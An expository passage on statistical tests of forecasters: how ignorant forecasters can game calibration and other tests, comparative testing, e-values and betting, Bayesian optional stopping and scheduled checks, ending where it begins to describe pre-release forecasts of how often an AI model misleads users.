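The forecasters so far have stated their honest opinions. Someone who only wants a reputation can instead study the test and pick probabilities that will pass it. Economists and statisticians have studied such *strategic forecasters* since the 1990s. Their central result is that, under broad conditions, someone who knows nothing can pass any test that reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities.

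*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a test that is easy to pass without knowing anything about the weather. The test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. On each later day, he says 0% if his forecasts so far add up to more than the number of rainy days, and 100% if they add up to less. The two totals then always differ by exactly half a day, whatever the weather, so after 100 days the average forecast is half a percentage point away from the frequency of rain.

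Grouping the forecasts by stated probability exposes this trick, since it may have rained on many of the 0% days. But a cleverer forecaster can pass that check too.

### Calibration against any weather

A full calibration check looks at each stated probability separately. Suppose the forecaster has said p on $n_t(p)$ of the first t days, and it rained on a fraction $\rho_t(p)$ of those. The calibration score is

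$$C_t=\sum_p \frac{n_t(p)}{t}\,\bigl(\rho_t(p)-p\bigr)^2,$$

and a forecaster is calibrated in the long run if this score shrinks to zero.

No fixed rule can achieve that against every sequence of weather. An adversary who controls the weather and sees each forecast first can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting as one in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

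A small example shows why randomness helps. A sceptic buys a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains when the forecast is below 50%, and one that pays 1 dollar if it stays dry otherwise. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can choose the weather so that the sceptic gains at least 50 cents a day. Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The sceptic's ticket costs 49 cents in both cases. If it rains, the sceptic gains 51 cents when the forecast was 49% and loses 49 cents when it was 51%, for an average gain of 1 cent. The average gain is the same if it stays dry. Choosing between 49.9% and 50.1% instead reduces the average gain to a tenth of a cent.

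Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof in which the forecaster uses only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the adversary had to announce a plan first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over a long record, the expected calibration score would then be at most 1/k. By the *minimax theorem*, a basic result of game theory, the order of announcement does not matter in a game like this, so a forecaster who has a good reply to every random plan also has one random plan that is good against every sequence.

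The same kind of argument covers many finer checks, such as testing the forecasts separately on weekends, on days after rain, or on days when the forecast was above 70%. Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can simultaneously pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. The guarantee is only that past forecasts will agree with past outcomes at some distant date, so the next forecast may still be useless.

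### Every test that passes the truth

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that replacing calibration with a better test does not solve the problem. Call a complete set of probabilities for every possible sequence of outcomes a *law*. Suppose that a test gives its verdict by a fixed date, and that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the true law is. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the law can randomize their forecasts so that they pass at least 95% of the time, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

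The proof again swaps the order of play:

$$\max_{\text{random plans}}\ \min_{\text{sequences}}\ P(\text{pass})\;=\;\min_{\text{laws}}\ \max_{\text{forecasts}}\ P(\text{pass})\;\ge\;0.95.$$

On the right, the adversary announces a law and the forecaster then states it, which passes 95% of the time by assumption. On the left, the forecaster commits to a random plan and the adversary then picks the worst sequence for it. The adversary gains nothing by choosing among several laws at random, because a random mixture of laws is itself a law that the forecaster could state.

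The result depends on four conditions:

- The test reaches its verdict in a finite time.
- The forecaster can randomise.
- The forecaster knows the test.
- The test has to pass the truth under every possible law, with no restriction on how the outcomes arise.

Olszewski and Sandroni allow a test with no final date, as long as it can reject only on the basis of the forecasts and outcomes so far. An ignorant forecaster can still pass, with a probability as close to the informed forecaster's as desired. They also restate the result as a contract that pays for a forecast and punishes the forecaster if the test later rejects it. If every informed expert would accept the contract, an ignorant one will too, however severe the punishment and even when judging the contract by its worst case. Shmaya, in *Many inspections are manipulable* (2008), extends the result to tests whose verdict comes only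 after an infinite record, subject to a technical condition.

Keeping the test secret helps somewhat. Foster and Vohra suggest that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, but Olszewski and Sandroni point out that this requires knowing the odds of each. They prove that no random plan has a positive guaranteed chance of passing every test that passes the true probabilities at least half the time.

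### Defensive forecasting

A sceptic who bets against a forecaster and rejects them once the capital reaches 20 is running this kind of test, since a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) shows how to beat the sceptic. Each day the sceptic announces how the bet will depend on the forecast, and the forecaster then solves a one-day game like the one with the 49-cent tickets. By using finer and finer probabilities, the forecaster can keep the total of the small daily losses below any chosen limit.

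Vovk and Shafer compare the sceptic's capital with that of an imaginary gambler who bets that the forecaster's random draws are not random. The sceptic's capital never exceeds the gambler's by more than, say, 1%. If the draws are random, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. So the sceptic has at most about a 5% chance of rejecting the ignorant forecaster, nearly the same limit as for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

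If the sceptic's bet changes smoothly with the forecast, the forecaster does not even need to randomise. Let S(p) be the number of rain tickets the sceptic would buy at a forecast of p, with negative numbers for bets against rain. The sceptic's gain is

$$S(p)\,(y-p),$$

where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If S(p) is zero somewhere, the forecaster states that p and the sceptic has no bet. If S(p) is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, and the rain tickets cost as much as they can ever pay. If it is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0%. Vovk, Shafer and Akimichi Takemura named this method *defensive forecasting*.

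If a sceptic believes the chance of rain is 70% and places the likelihood-ratio bet, the defensive forecaster also says 70%. The forecaster has copied the sceptic's opinion, so the sceptic's capital doesn't change. Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

K29, the algorithm that did worse than a constant 50% in the baseball comparison, is a defensive forecaster. Choe and Ramdas show that it gave Washington between a 49.1% and 51.6% chance of winning each game of the 2019 World Series.

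A sceptic can try to cover many weaknesses by splitting the money among many strategies, but the forecaster then only has to keep the total low. If the sceptic divides the money equally among 1,000 strategies, one of them can multiply its share nearly 20,000 times while the total stays below 20 times the starting amount. An analyst who happened to choose that strategy alone, and kept it secret, would have caught the forecaster.

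### Restricting what nature can do

One way to keep an ignorant forecaster from passing is to require the test to pass a forecaster who states the true law only for some laws, rather than for every law. Suppose everyone agrees that a town has the same chance of rain every day, and each forecaster must name that chance in advance. The ignorant forecaster can no longer state a lottery over constant chances, because the lottery's chance of rain would change from day to day as the weather gave evidence of which constant had been picked.

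*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows when a restriction like this is enough. The tester invents a Bayesian forecaster who spreads belief over the permitted laws. If some way of spreading that belief produces forecasts that are far from every permitted law, then there is a test that ignorant forecasters cannot manipulate. The tester can compare each forecaster with the Bayesian, passing a forecaster only if they gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

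In the town with a constant chance of rain, the Bayesian could start by treating all chances from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If it then rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who said 30% every day assigned that record 8.8 times the probability the Bayesian did, while one who said 50% every day assigned it only 0.002 times the Bayesian's probability. The ignorant forecaster might guess the right chance, but has no strategy that works for every possible chance.

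Not every restriction helps. Olszewski and Sandroni note that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if the chance of rain always lies between, say, 20% and 80%. Their theorem does not hold if the chance never falls in a middle band such as 40% to 60%, because a mixture of high and low chances can land inside that band. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) restricts the laws to ones that a forecaster can learn from data, as in most standard statistical models. Its test requires the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. The drawback of all these restrictions is that the test may reject a correct forecaster if they do not hold.

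The tester can also ask for more than one forecast at a time. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), by Olszewski and Sandroni, describes a test that passes a forecaster who knows the truth and defeats ignorant ones, without restricting the laws that could generate the data. The forecaster must state a complete theory at the start, including predictions that would follow events that may never happen. Few public forecasters could do that, and Foster and Vohra warn that catching an ignorant forecaster can take an extremely long time.

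A strategy for passing without knowing anything may also exist but be too hard to compute. Foster and Vohra describe a simple test, devised by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster who knows nothing could pass it only by factoring such numbers.

### A rival who knows more

Comparison with a better-informed rival can expose a forecaster who would pass any test taken alone. Suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the chance of rain is 20% or 80%. A forecaster who cannot see the coin and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A rival who can see it says 20% or 80%, and after about 16 days the record will typically be 20 times as likely under the rival's forecasts as under the constant 50%.

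Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test can identify that expert by comparing the probabilities each gave to the observed outcomes. The test can be made as reliable as desired within a number of periods fixed in advance. It may fail if the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the truth nearly all the time, but then choosing the wrong expert does little harm. They explain that the impossibility result relied on treating a lottery over probability laws as a single law. That step fails when there is an informed rival, because the rival's forecasts reveal which law the lottery picked.

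*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses *cross-calibration*, which groups periods by what both experts forecast. In the months when one expert gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and the other gave 30%, unemployment cannot have risen both 40% and 30% of the time, so with enough such months at least one expert fails. An expert who knows the true probability law passes with probability 1, while a false expert fails for all but a small set of true laws, where "small" is meant in a topological sense and does not mean improbable.

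These results hold only if at least one candidate is an informed expert. In *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni prove that experts who are all ignorant can still pass a test that controls the risk of rejecting the truth, even without coordinating. Two ignorant experts can rarely both pass Feinberg and Stewart's stricter test, but it also rejects some true experts.

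A rival also doesn't help if the ignorant forecaster knows the rival's forecasts in advance, because those forecasts are then part of a known test.

### What carries over to bets against a baseline

Unlike in these tests of truth, a forecaster passes a test of skill against a baseline only if a bettor backing the forecaster turns 1 into 20. If the baseline's probabilities are true, forecasting f when the baseline is b worsens the expected Brier score by (f − b)², so no strategy, random or otherwise, can expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the bettor's chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%.

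No ignorant forecaster can guarantee more than a 5% chance of passing on every sequence of outcomes, because a plan that did so would also pass more than 5% of the time when the baseline was true. This is consistent with Sandroni's theorem because the test can fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If the baseline is right, an informed forecaster states the same probabilities, so the capital stays at 1 and the forecaster never passes.

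A forecaster who knows nothing can almost certainly pass if the threshold is too low. Pomatto describes a test that a forecaster passes by giving the outcomes any higher probability than a fixed baseline did. Over 20 days there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of rain. The forecaster picks one at random, declares it impossible, and raises the baseline's probabilities for all the others in proportion. The forecaster then fails only if that pattern occurs, which has a chance of less than one in a million. But if the baseline was a fair coin, a passing forecaster gives the outcomes only 1.000001 times the baseline's probability, which is far below a factor of 20 and is no evidence of skill.

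The protection also disappears if the baseline is poor. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone who looks up that average can beat a baseline of 50%. With the face-value bet on the score difference, a forecaster who says 30% every day reaches 20 in about 140 days. The result is correct, since 30% is a better forecast than 50%, but almost anyone could have made that forecast.

Investors have a similar problem with fund managers. Foster and Vohra explain that managers can use derivatives to hide the risk of rare, large losses and look good for long periods on standard measures. One proposed remedy is a measure on which an uninformed investor cannot improve their score by departing from a benchmark portfolio. A manager can then show skill by beating the benchmark, without knowing the true probabilities of every return.

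### Easy questions, borrowed forecasts and vague wording

Forecasters can manipulate a record without using game theory. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (2021) reports that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have an incentive to misstate their opinions. Suppose ten people all think an event has a 60% chance, and the best score wins a prize, split if there is a tie. If all ten say 60%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 100% instead, that person has a 60% chance of winning all of it. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because the contestants care about rank rather than expected score. Over a longer record, a bettor who takes forecasts of 100% at face value loses everything the first time one is wrong.

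Easy questions make a forecaster's average score look good and make a crude baseline easy to beat. If a forecaster assigns 99% to near-certainties and the baseline assigns 50%, eleven hits in a row are enough to bring the capital above 20. A sensible baseline would also assign 99%, so the forecaster would gain nothing.

A forecaster who copies the baseline cannot pass the betting test, because identical forecasts have a score difference of zero. The copying can still mislead a reader who looks only at average scores, since the copyist will appear as accurate as the baseline. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass, however, by copying someone better than the baseline. In the baseball data, the bookmakers clearly beat forecasts based on each team's winning record, so anyone who copied the bookmakers' odds would also have beaten that baseline, even with no knowledge of baseball. The copied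 forecasts would have been good, but a client paying for original expertise should use the best free public forecast as the baseline.

Vague wording undermines the test, because someone decides what the prediction meant after seeing what happened. "The economy will face serious difficulties next year" can fit almost any year. Suppose a guesser persuades the judge to count one miss in five as a hit. The hit rate rises from 50% to 60%, and a bettor who stakes 0.2 of current wealth on each call will typically reach 20 times the starting wealth after about 149 calls. Ville's inequality doesn't apply, because the bets are no longer fair. The wording, the deadline and the source that will settle the question all have to be fixed before the outcome is known.

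### Choosing the questions in advance

Forecasters can use the whole record so far to choose their next question without invalidating the test, as long as they choose before the outcome is known. If the null hypothesis holds for every available question, each bet is fair or unfavourable given the past, whichever one the forecaster chooses. Ramdas and colleagues make the same point about experiments, where the bettor can switch to a different one in the next round.

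The result then applies only to the chosen questions. Suppose a forecaster answers 60 of 300 questions and beats the baseline's Brier score by an average of 0.05 on them. If they would have done worse than the baseline by an average of 0.02 on the other 240, their average over all 300 would be 0.006 worse than the baseline. A reader who plans to bring the forecaster every question needs the average over all 300, which the record does not contain.

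Selection can also turn a good baseline into a poor one. The historical average of 30% may be a fair forecast for a day picked at random, but suppose it rains on 80% of the days that begin with dark clouds. A forecaster who answers only on those days, and always says 80%, will typically reach 20 in about 22 forecasts just by noticing the clouds. The analyst can prevent this by using the historical average for those days as the baseline.

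A guesser can pass, however, by dropping questions once their answers start to emerge. If the guesser withdraws half of the forecasts that are about to fail, two-thirds of the remaining forecasts will be correct, and a bettor with a stake of 0.4 will typically reach 20 after about 55 of them. The bets are fair only if every forecast stays in the record once made and any rule for cancelling a question does not depend on which way the answer is going.

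## Are Bayesian updating or scheduled checks better ways to handle repeated looks?

Two older methods also allow repeated looks at a growing record. A Bayesian analyst updates the odds on a hypothesis after each outcome and, on the strictest Bayesian view, doesn't need to know why the record stops where it does. Medical researchers more often schedule a few looks in advance and set a stricter threshold for each.

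### Why the stopping rule might not matter

Suppose a forecaster gets 13 hits in 18 calls, and the last call is a miss. If the plan was to stop after 18 calls, the p-value is 0.048. If the plan was to stop at the fifth miss, the p-value is 0.025, which is the chance that a guesser needs at least 18 calls to make five misses. The calls and outcomes are the same in both cases, so the p-values differ only because the stopping plans do.

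A Bayesian gets one answer for both plans. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{skill}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{no skill}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{no skill})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{skill})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{no skill})}.$$

The first term on the right is the *prior odds*, and the second is the *Bayes factor*. A decision to stop depends only on the calls so far, so it multiplies the top and bottom of the Bayes factor by the same number, which cancels. If "skill" means a 70% hit rate and "no skill" means 50%, the Bayes factor is 6.2 under either plan. A bettor with a stake of 0.4 finishes with capital equal to the Bayes factor.

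The general idea is called the *likelihood principle*. Two sets of data carry the same evidence if their probabilities are proportional across all the hypotheses being compared. Chugg and colleagues retell a story by John Pratt that shows the principle's appeal. A statistician analyses an engineer's voltage readings, then notices that the engineer's meter stops at 10. None of the readings reached 10, but the p-value has to change because some could have. The engineer says she would have switched to a high-range meter if any had, so the original p-value is correct. The next day she discovers that the high-range meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis, even though the readings are the same.

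In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two milder principles. The first allows an analyst to discard any detail of the data that gives no information about the hypotheses. Under the second, evidence depends only on the experiment actually performed, even if a coin toss chose it. Many statisticians accept both but reject the conclusion, which would rule out ordinary p-values. Statisticians still disagree about whether the proof works.

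### Do the odds keep their meaning?

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder (2014) tested the Bayesian claim by simulation in *Optional stopping*. He generated 20,000 small experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, then calculated the posterior odds for each, starting from even odds. If the odds are accurate, experiments with odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect should come from the no-effect group about 3.5 times as often as from the other group. The actual counts were 3,072 and 858, a ratio of 3.6.

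He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until it had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1, and the final odds now clumped at the two limits. But among experiments that ended at any given odds, the ratio of the two groups still matched those odds. This was also true when he stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, even though that rule gave a false positive in 11.5% of the experiments with no effect.

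Posterior odds also separate the evidence from the reader's initial opinion, which a p-value doesn't take into account. Rouder imagines asking 1,000 coins to land tails, and 527 do. The p-value is below 0.05, but the Bayes factor in favour of a 52.5% chance of tails over 50% is only 4.3. A reader who started with odds of a million to one against the request having any effect should still hold odds of about 235,000 to one against it.

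A theorem that D. Kerridge proved in 1963, which is Ville's inequality in Bayesian terms, limits how often Bayesian updating can mislead. If the null hypothesis is a single definite claim and is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k, under any stopping rule. So when such a null is true, someone who starts from even odds and waits as long as they like for odds of 20 to 1 against it will be misled at most 5% of the time.

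### A guesser who reaches 20 to 1

Kerridge's bound can fail when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. Suppose an analyst tests "the hit rate is at most 50%" with a prior spread evenly over rates from 0 to 50%, and represents skill by an even spread from 50% to 100%. Four hits in a row then give a Bayes factor of 31, and a guesser gets four in a row one time in 16. A guesser has a 16% chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20 within 20 calls, and will eventually reach any value by the law of the iterated logarithm.

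The bound does hold on average over the prior. If the unskilled forecaster's hit rate were drawn at random between 0 and 50%, the Bayes factor would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Most forecasters in that range are bad and never come close to 20, which offsets the higher chance for guessers, whose hit rates are near 50%. The average bound therefore doesn't guarantee a reader the same 5% limit against a guesser.

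For 13 hits out of 18, this Bayes factor is 30. If the null is instead a hit rate of exactly 50%, the same record gives 3.1, which is also the capital of the bettor who spread money evenly over hit rates above 50%. The broad null includes many forecasters who would hardly ever produce such a record, so rejecting it looks easier than rejecting the hypothesis that the forecaster is guessing.

Polson and colleagues state that a Bayes factor has an expectation of 1 under the prior-averaged null, whereas an e-value must have an expectation of at most 1 under every member of the null. When the null is a single hypothesis, there is nothing to average over, so the Bayes factor is an e-value and its running value is an e-process, for any prior on the alternative that the analyst fixes in advance.

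For broader nulls, Chugg and colleagues report that under mild conditions exactly one prior on the null turns the Bayes factor into an e-value, and that this prior depends on the prior for the alternative. For the null "at most 50%", it puts all its weight on 50%. In the Bayesian t-test, which asks whether an average is zero when the data's variability is unknown, the usual prior for that variability makes the Bayes factor an e-process, provided the data follow a bell curve.

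### Priors that nobody believes

Rouder's simulations drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated them without this assumption. They ran the Bayesian t-test with its default prior for effect size but gave every real effect the same size, 0.3 standard deviations. With ten observations per experiment, the stated odds were slightly off. When experiments could stop once the odds reached 10 to 1, the stated odds at early stops were on average well above the true odds. Other plausible effect sizes gave similar results.

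The default prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. de Heide and Grünwald apply it to a fertiliser for corn that normally grows to 2 metres. If heights have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the prior implies more than a one in twenty chance that the fertiliser adds 6 metres or more. Few people believe that, but analysts use the prior because it has convenient mathematical properties.

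Another default, Jeffreys' prior for a coin, makes a hit rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as likely as one between 49% and 51%. Anyone who believed this should accept a gamble that pays 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this gamble to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and most declined.

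Some default priors depend on the design of the experiment. A standard prior for regression, for example, is wider or narrower depending on which doses the researchers tested. If they planned 40 pots of plants and look at the results after 23, it is unclear whether the 40 planned pots or the 23 observed ones should determine the prior. Jeffreys' prior for a coin's probability of heads also changes with the stopping rule, so an analyst who uses it still needs to know that rule.

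*Improper* priors, which spread belief so widely that the total is infinite, also cause trouble. An analyst with a completely flat prior for an average can decide to collect data until the 95% interval excludes zero, and that plan is certain to succeed even if the true average is zero. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld studied this problem in 1996 under the name "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". With a proper prior, nobody can plan to convince themselves of a claim, because the expected posterior probability equals the prior probability. A claim that starts at 5%, for example, has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%.

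Both hypotheses can also be wrong. Sanborn and Hills (2014), in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, accept that the Bayesian interpretation does not depend on the stopping rule, but object that a determined experimenter can use the rule to get a desired result. Suppose an analyst compares a 60% hit rate with a 40% one, and the forecaster is guessing, with a true hit rate of 50%. Each hit multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each miss divides them by 1.5, so the odds rise and fall at random and will at some point exceed 10 to 1 in favour of 60%. Rouder answers that odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful information, whenever the experiment stops. That is a fair defence of the odds, but the analyst must then include the right hypotheses, and for a forecaster one of these should be the baseline.

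These problems do not refute the likelihood principle. Someone who would really bet at the odds in their prior can ignore the stopping rule, and de Heide and Grünwald agree. But a public record has many readers, who can agree on an error guarantee even if their priors differ. The safest Bayesian report for them is a Bayes factor against a single, fully specified null, with a proper prior on the alternative fixed in advance. Readers who find that alternative credible can use the Bayes factor to update their odds, and because it is an e-process, its error guarantee holds under repeated looks.

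The Bayesian approach has one clear advantage when someone has to act. Ville's inequality controls the error rate for any threshold but says nothing about which threshold to use. Polson and colleagues derive one from the prior odds and the costs of the two possible mistakes:

$$\text{threshold}=\text{prior odds against skill}\times\frac{\text{cost of trusting a forecaster with no skill}}{\text{cost of ignoring a skilled one}}.$$

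If the prior odds against skill are 9 to 1 and trusting an unskilled forecaster is twice as bad as passing over a skilled one, a Bayes factor of 18 in favor of skill is enough to justify trusting the forecaster. If misplaced trust is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 450.

### Looking on a schedule

A *group-sequential* test uses ordinary p-values at a small number of planned looks, with thresholds set to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which is a p-value of about 0.022 for a two-sided test with three evenly spaced looks. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very strict and then loosen, which for three looks are about 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045. Their version rarely stops early, but its final test is nearly as powerful as a single test at the end.

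Both designs originally required a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced this with *alpha-spending*, in which researchers choose in advance how much of the 5% they may use by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. They can then add or move a look, as long as the results so far don't influence its timing.

In the funder's project, a planned early look can keep a guesser's chance of passing below 5% without raising the number of hits required at call 18. Claiming skill at 10 of 13, or at 13 of 18 after an extension, gave a guesser a 6.3% chance of passing. Suppose instead that the plan is to claim skill at 11 of 13, and otherwise to make five more calls and claim it at 13 of 18. A guesser then has a 1.1% chance of passing at the first look and a further 3.9% chance at the second, for a total just under 5%. A single test at call 18 would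 also have required 13 hits. However, a forecaster who gets 10 of the first 13 right has to make the five extra calls.

With this plan, 13 hits out of 18 are enough to declare skill at the 5% level, though they were not enough for the bettor. The scheduled test gains this advantage by giving up flexibility. If a forecaster finishes with 12 of 18, no allowance is left, and the test cannot declare skill however many calls are added. The plan also doesn't cover a journalist who quotes the record at call 15. Patra and Jha write that these procedures keep their guarantees "under the monitoring they were designed for".

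The schedule is easy to follow when outcomes arrive in batches. AI developers normally don't time model releases around a forecaster's record, so the release dates can serve as the looks. With three releases, an analyst could test each batch of predictions separately and claim skill if any p-value is below about 1.67%, a third of 5%. The chance of a false claim is then at most 5% however the batches depend on each other, provided each p-value is valid given the earlier results. If the number of releases is unknown, the thresholds could be 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never total more than 5%.

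A fixed check after each release is enough if the analyst has written down the thresholds and nobody will make a claim from part of a batch. The project can stop after a good or bad result, because cancelling later checks only removes chances of a false claim. A single decision on a date chosen in advance needs no adjustment for repeated looks. In each case, the p-value for a batch still has to allow for predictions that succeed or fail together.

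Separate checks do not accumulate evidence, so a forecaster who does fairly well on every release may never pass a check. An analyst can pool the results in a group-sequential test, but needs a plan for the whole series. Testing by betting is the better choice for a public record that has no planned end and that anyone may quote on any day.

### What anytime validity costs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting real skill. For a forecaster with a true hit rate of 70%, the bettor took about 36 calls on average to reach 20 at the ideal stake of 0.4. An ordinary test applied once to the record needs 37 calls for 80% power. The first figure is an average wait and the second is the record length needed for a given power, so their closeness doesn't show that the freedom to stop at any time requires no extra calls.

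But they measure different things, because the bettor's average includes quick successes and long waits. The next table gives each method's chance of detecting the 70% forecaster within a record of a given length.

| Calls in the record | Hits needed in a single test | Power of the single test | Bettor's chance of having reached 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 42% | 9% |
| 18 | 13 | 53% | 24% |
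| 37 | 24 | 81% | 64% |

The loss is greatest in short records. A single miss delays the bettor's earliest opportunity from call 9 to call 12. The bettor would need a record of roughly 55 calls to have an 80% chance of detection.

In return, the bettor often finishes early. For half of these forecasters, the bettor's capital passes 20 by call 30, and a bettor who gives up at call 37 uses 27 calls on average. A bettor who has not reached 20 by call 37 can also carry on, while someone who has failed the single test cannot. The disadvantage of betting is small for a long record of a forecaster with clear skill, but it matters much more for someone who has 15 predictions and needs an answer now.

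The figures for the bettor are also calculated with the right stake, which nobody knows in advance. Spreading the money over many stakes avoids a bad choice, but it halved the capital in the record of 13 hits out of 18. At a growth rate of 0.082 per call, doubling the capital to make up the difference takes another eight or nine calls.

An e-value test loses some power because its threshold of 20 has to limit false positives even at looks that never take place, including those after the study ends. In Patra and Jha's simulated trials of a reading app with no effect, 100 looks at an e-value gave a false positive in 2.2% of trials, although the method allows 5%. A lower threshold could have kept the rate within 5% in that study.

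### Betting with a deadline

A test can recover much of this power when the record has a known maximum length. Nick Koning and Sam van Meer showed in 2025 that any valid test for a fixed number of outcomes has an anytime-valid version with the same result at the end. Before each outcome, this version calculates the chance that the fixed-length test will reject at the end if the rest of the record comes from a guesser. Dividing that chance by the test's false-positive rate gives an e-process.

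The test that requires 13 hits out of 18 has a false-positive rate of 0.048. After 10 hits in 13 calls, the forecaster needs at least three more hits in the remaining five calls to pass, and a guesser would get them half the time. The e-value at that point is 0.5 divided by 0.048, or 10.4.

| Record so far | Deadline bet | Constant stake of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 13 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 of 13 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
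| 12 of 18 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 13 of 18 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
| 15 of 18 | 20.8 | 34 |

This is the all-or-nothing bet on "at least 13 of the next 18", with its value recalculated after each call. It has a 53% chance of detecting the 70% forecaster at call 18, the same as the single test, and anyone may stop at any point and read the e-value. The bettor must choose the deadline and the target before the first call. If the forecaster misses the target, later calls cannot be added to the same test. Exceeding the target does not raise the final e-value.

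Most projects have no hard deadline, but an early answer is worth more than a late one. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) let the analyst assign a value to rejecting the null at each possible time, then look for the bets that maximise expected value. They prove that the best bet depends only on the current capital and the time, so the analyst can ignore the order of earlier hits and misses. With a hard deadline and two fully specified hypotheses, the solution matches the most powerful fixed-length test.

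If the value of an answer instead fades at a constant rate, a constant stake is close to the best strategy. An impatient bettor should stake more than under the growth-rate rule, which raises the risk of ruin but improves the chance of an early result. As patience increases, the recommended stake approaches that of the growth-rate rule.

Clerico and colleagues choose the bets for independent outcomes and one specific alternative, such as a 70% hit rate. If the true rate is 60%, the error guarantee still holds, but the bets are no longer the best. The new methods therefore address the problem of not knowing when the record will be read, but the analyst still has to guess how good the forecaster is.

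### Objections to e-values

Two analysts with the same record and the same null hypothesis can report different e-values because they chose different stakes. Chugg and colleagues accept this criticism but point out that other methods share the weakness, since a problem usually has several valid p-values and Bayes factors depend on the prior. They concede that p-values are in a somewhat better position, because statisticians broadly agree that the best p-value is the one with the most power but agree less that the best e-value is the one with the highest growth rate. For a public record, the practical remedy is to publish the betting rule before the first outcome.

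E-values can also be logically inconsistent. Anyone whose hit rate is at most 50% also has a hit rate of at most 60%, so the evidence against the second claim should never be stronger than the evidence against the first. In some problems, the e-value with the highest growth rate violates this kind of rule. A method called *universal inference*, which divides by the probability of the data under whichever version of the null fits best in hindsight, always respects it. But when the alternative is a single hypothesis, the growth-optimal e-value is at least as large as the universal one for every possible outcome, so the consistency comes with weaker evidence.

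A strict supporter of the likelihood principle would complain that e-values depend on more than the data. Chugg and colleagues reply that every e-value is equal to or smaller than a likelihood ratio between some distribution and the null. To see this for a null with density p, multiply p by the e-value E and rescale so that the total probability is 1. The result is a density q, and because E has an expectation of at most 1 under the null,

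$$E \le \frac{q}{p}.$$

The distribution q may be one that nobody would propose as a theory of the data, as with the zip program and the random numbers. An e-process requires a description of what the analyst would observe at each step. Chugg and colleagues do not know whether an e-process can be made independent of that description when the hypotheses are complicated, so for such hypotheses the reply does not resolve the complaint about the engineer's broken voltmeter.

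An e-value doesn't give the probability that a forecaster has skill, but it can help a reader calculate one if it is also a Bayes factor with a credible alternative. Suppose a reader thinks that one forecaster in ten has a 70% hit rate and the other nine are guessers. The prior odds of skill are 1 to 9, and a capital of 6.2 raises them to 6.2 to 9, a probability of 41%. A capital of 20 raises the probability to 69%. If the bettor claims skill once capital reaches 20, a guesser has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly called skilled, but this reader still sees almost a one in three chance that the forecaster is guessing.

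## What records of predictions about AI behaviour exist, and how have they been tested?

AI developers would benefit from knowing, before they release a model, how often it will invent facts or mislead users. They usually test for such behaviour with prompts written or selected to be difficult. The results show how the model responds to difficult prompts, but not how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI published forecasts of those frequencies for one of the company's models, along with the rates that followed.

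### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reuse conversations that people had with the previous model:

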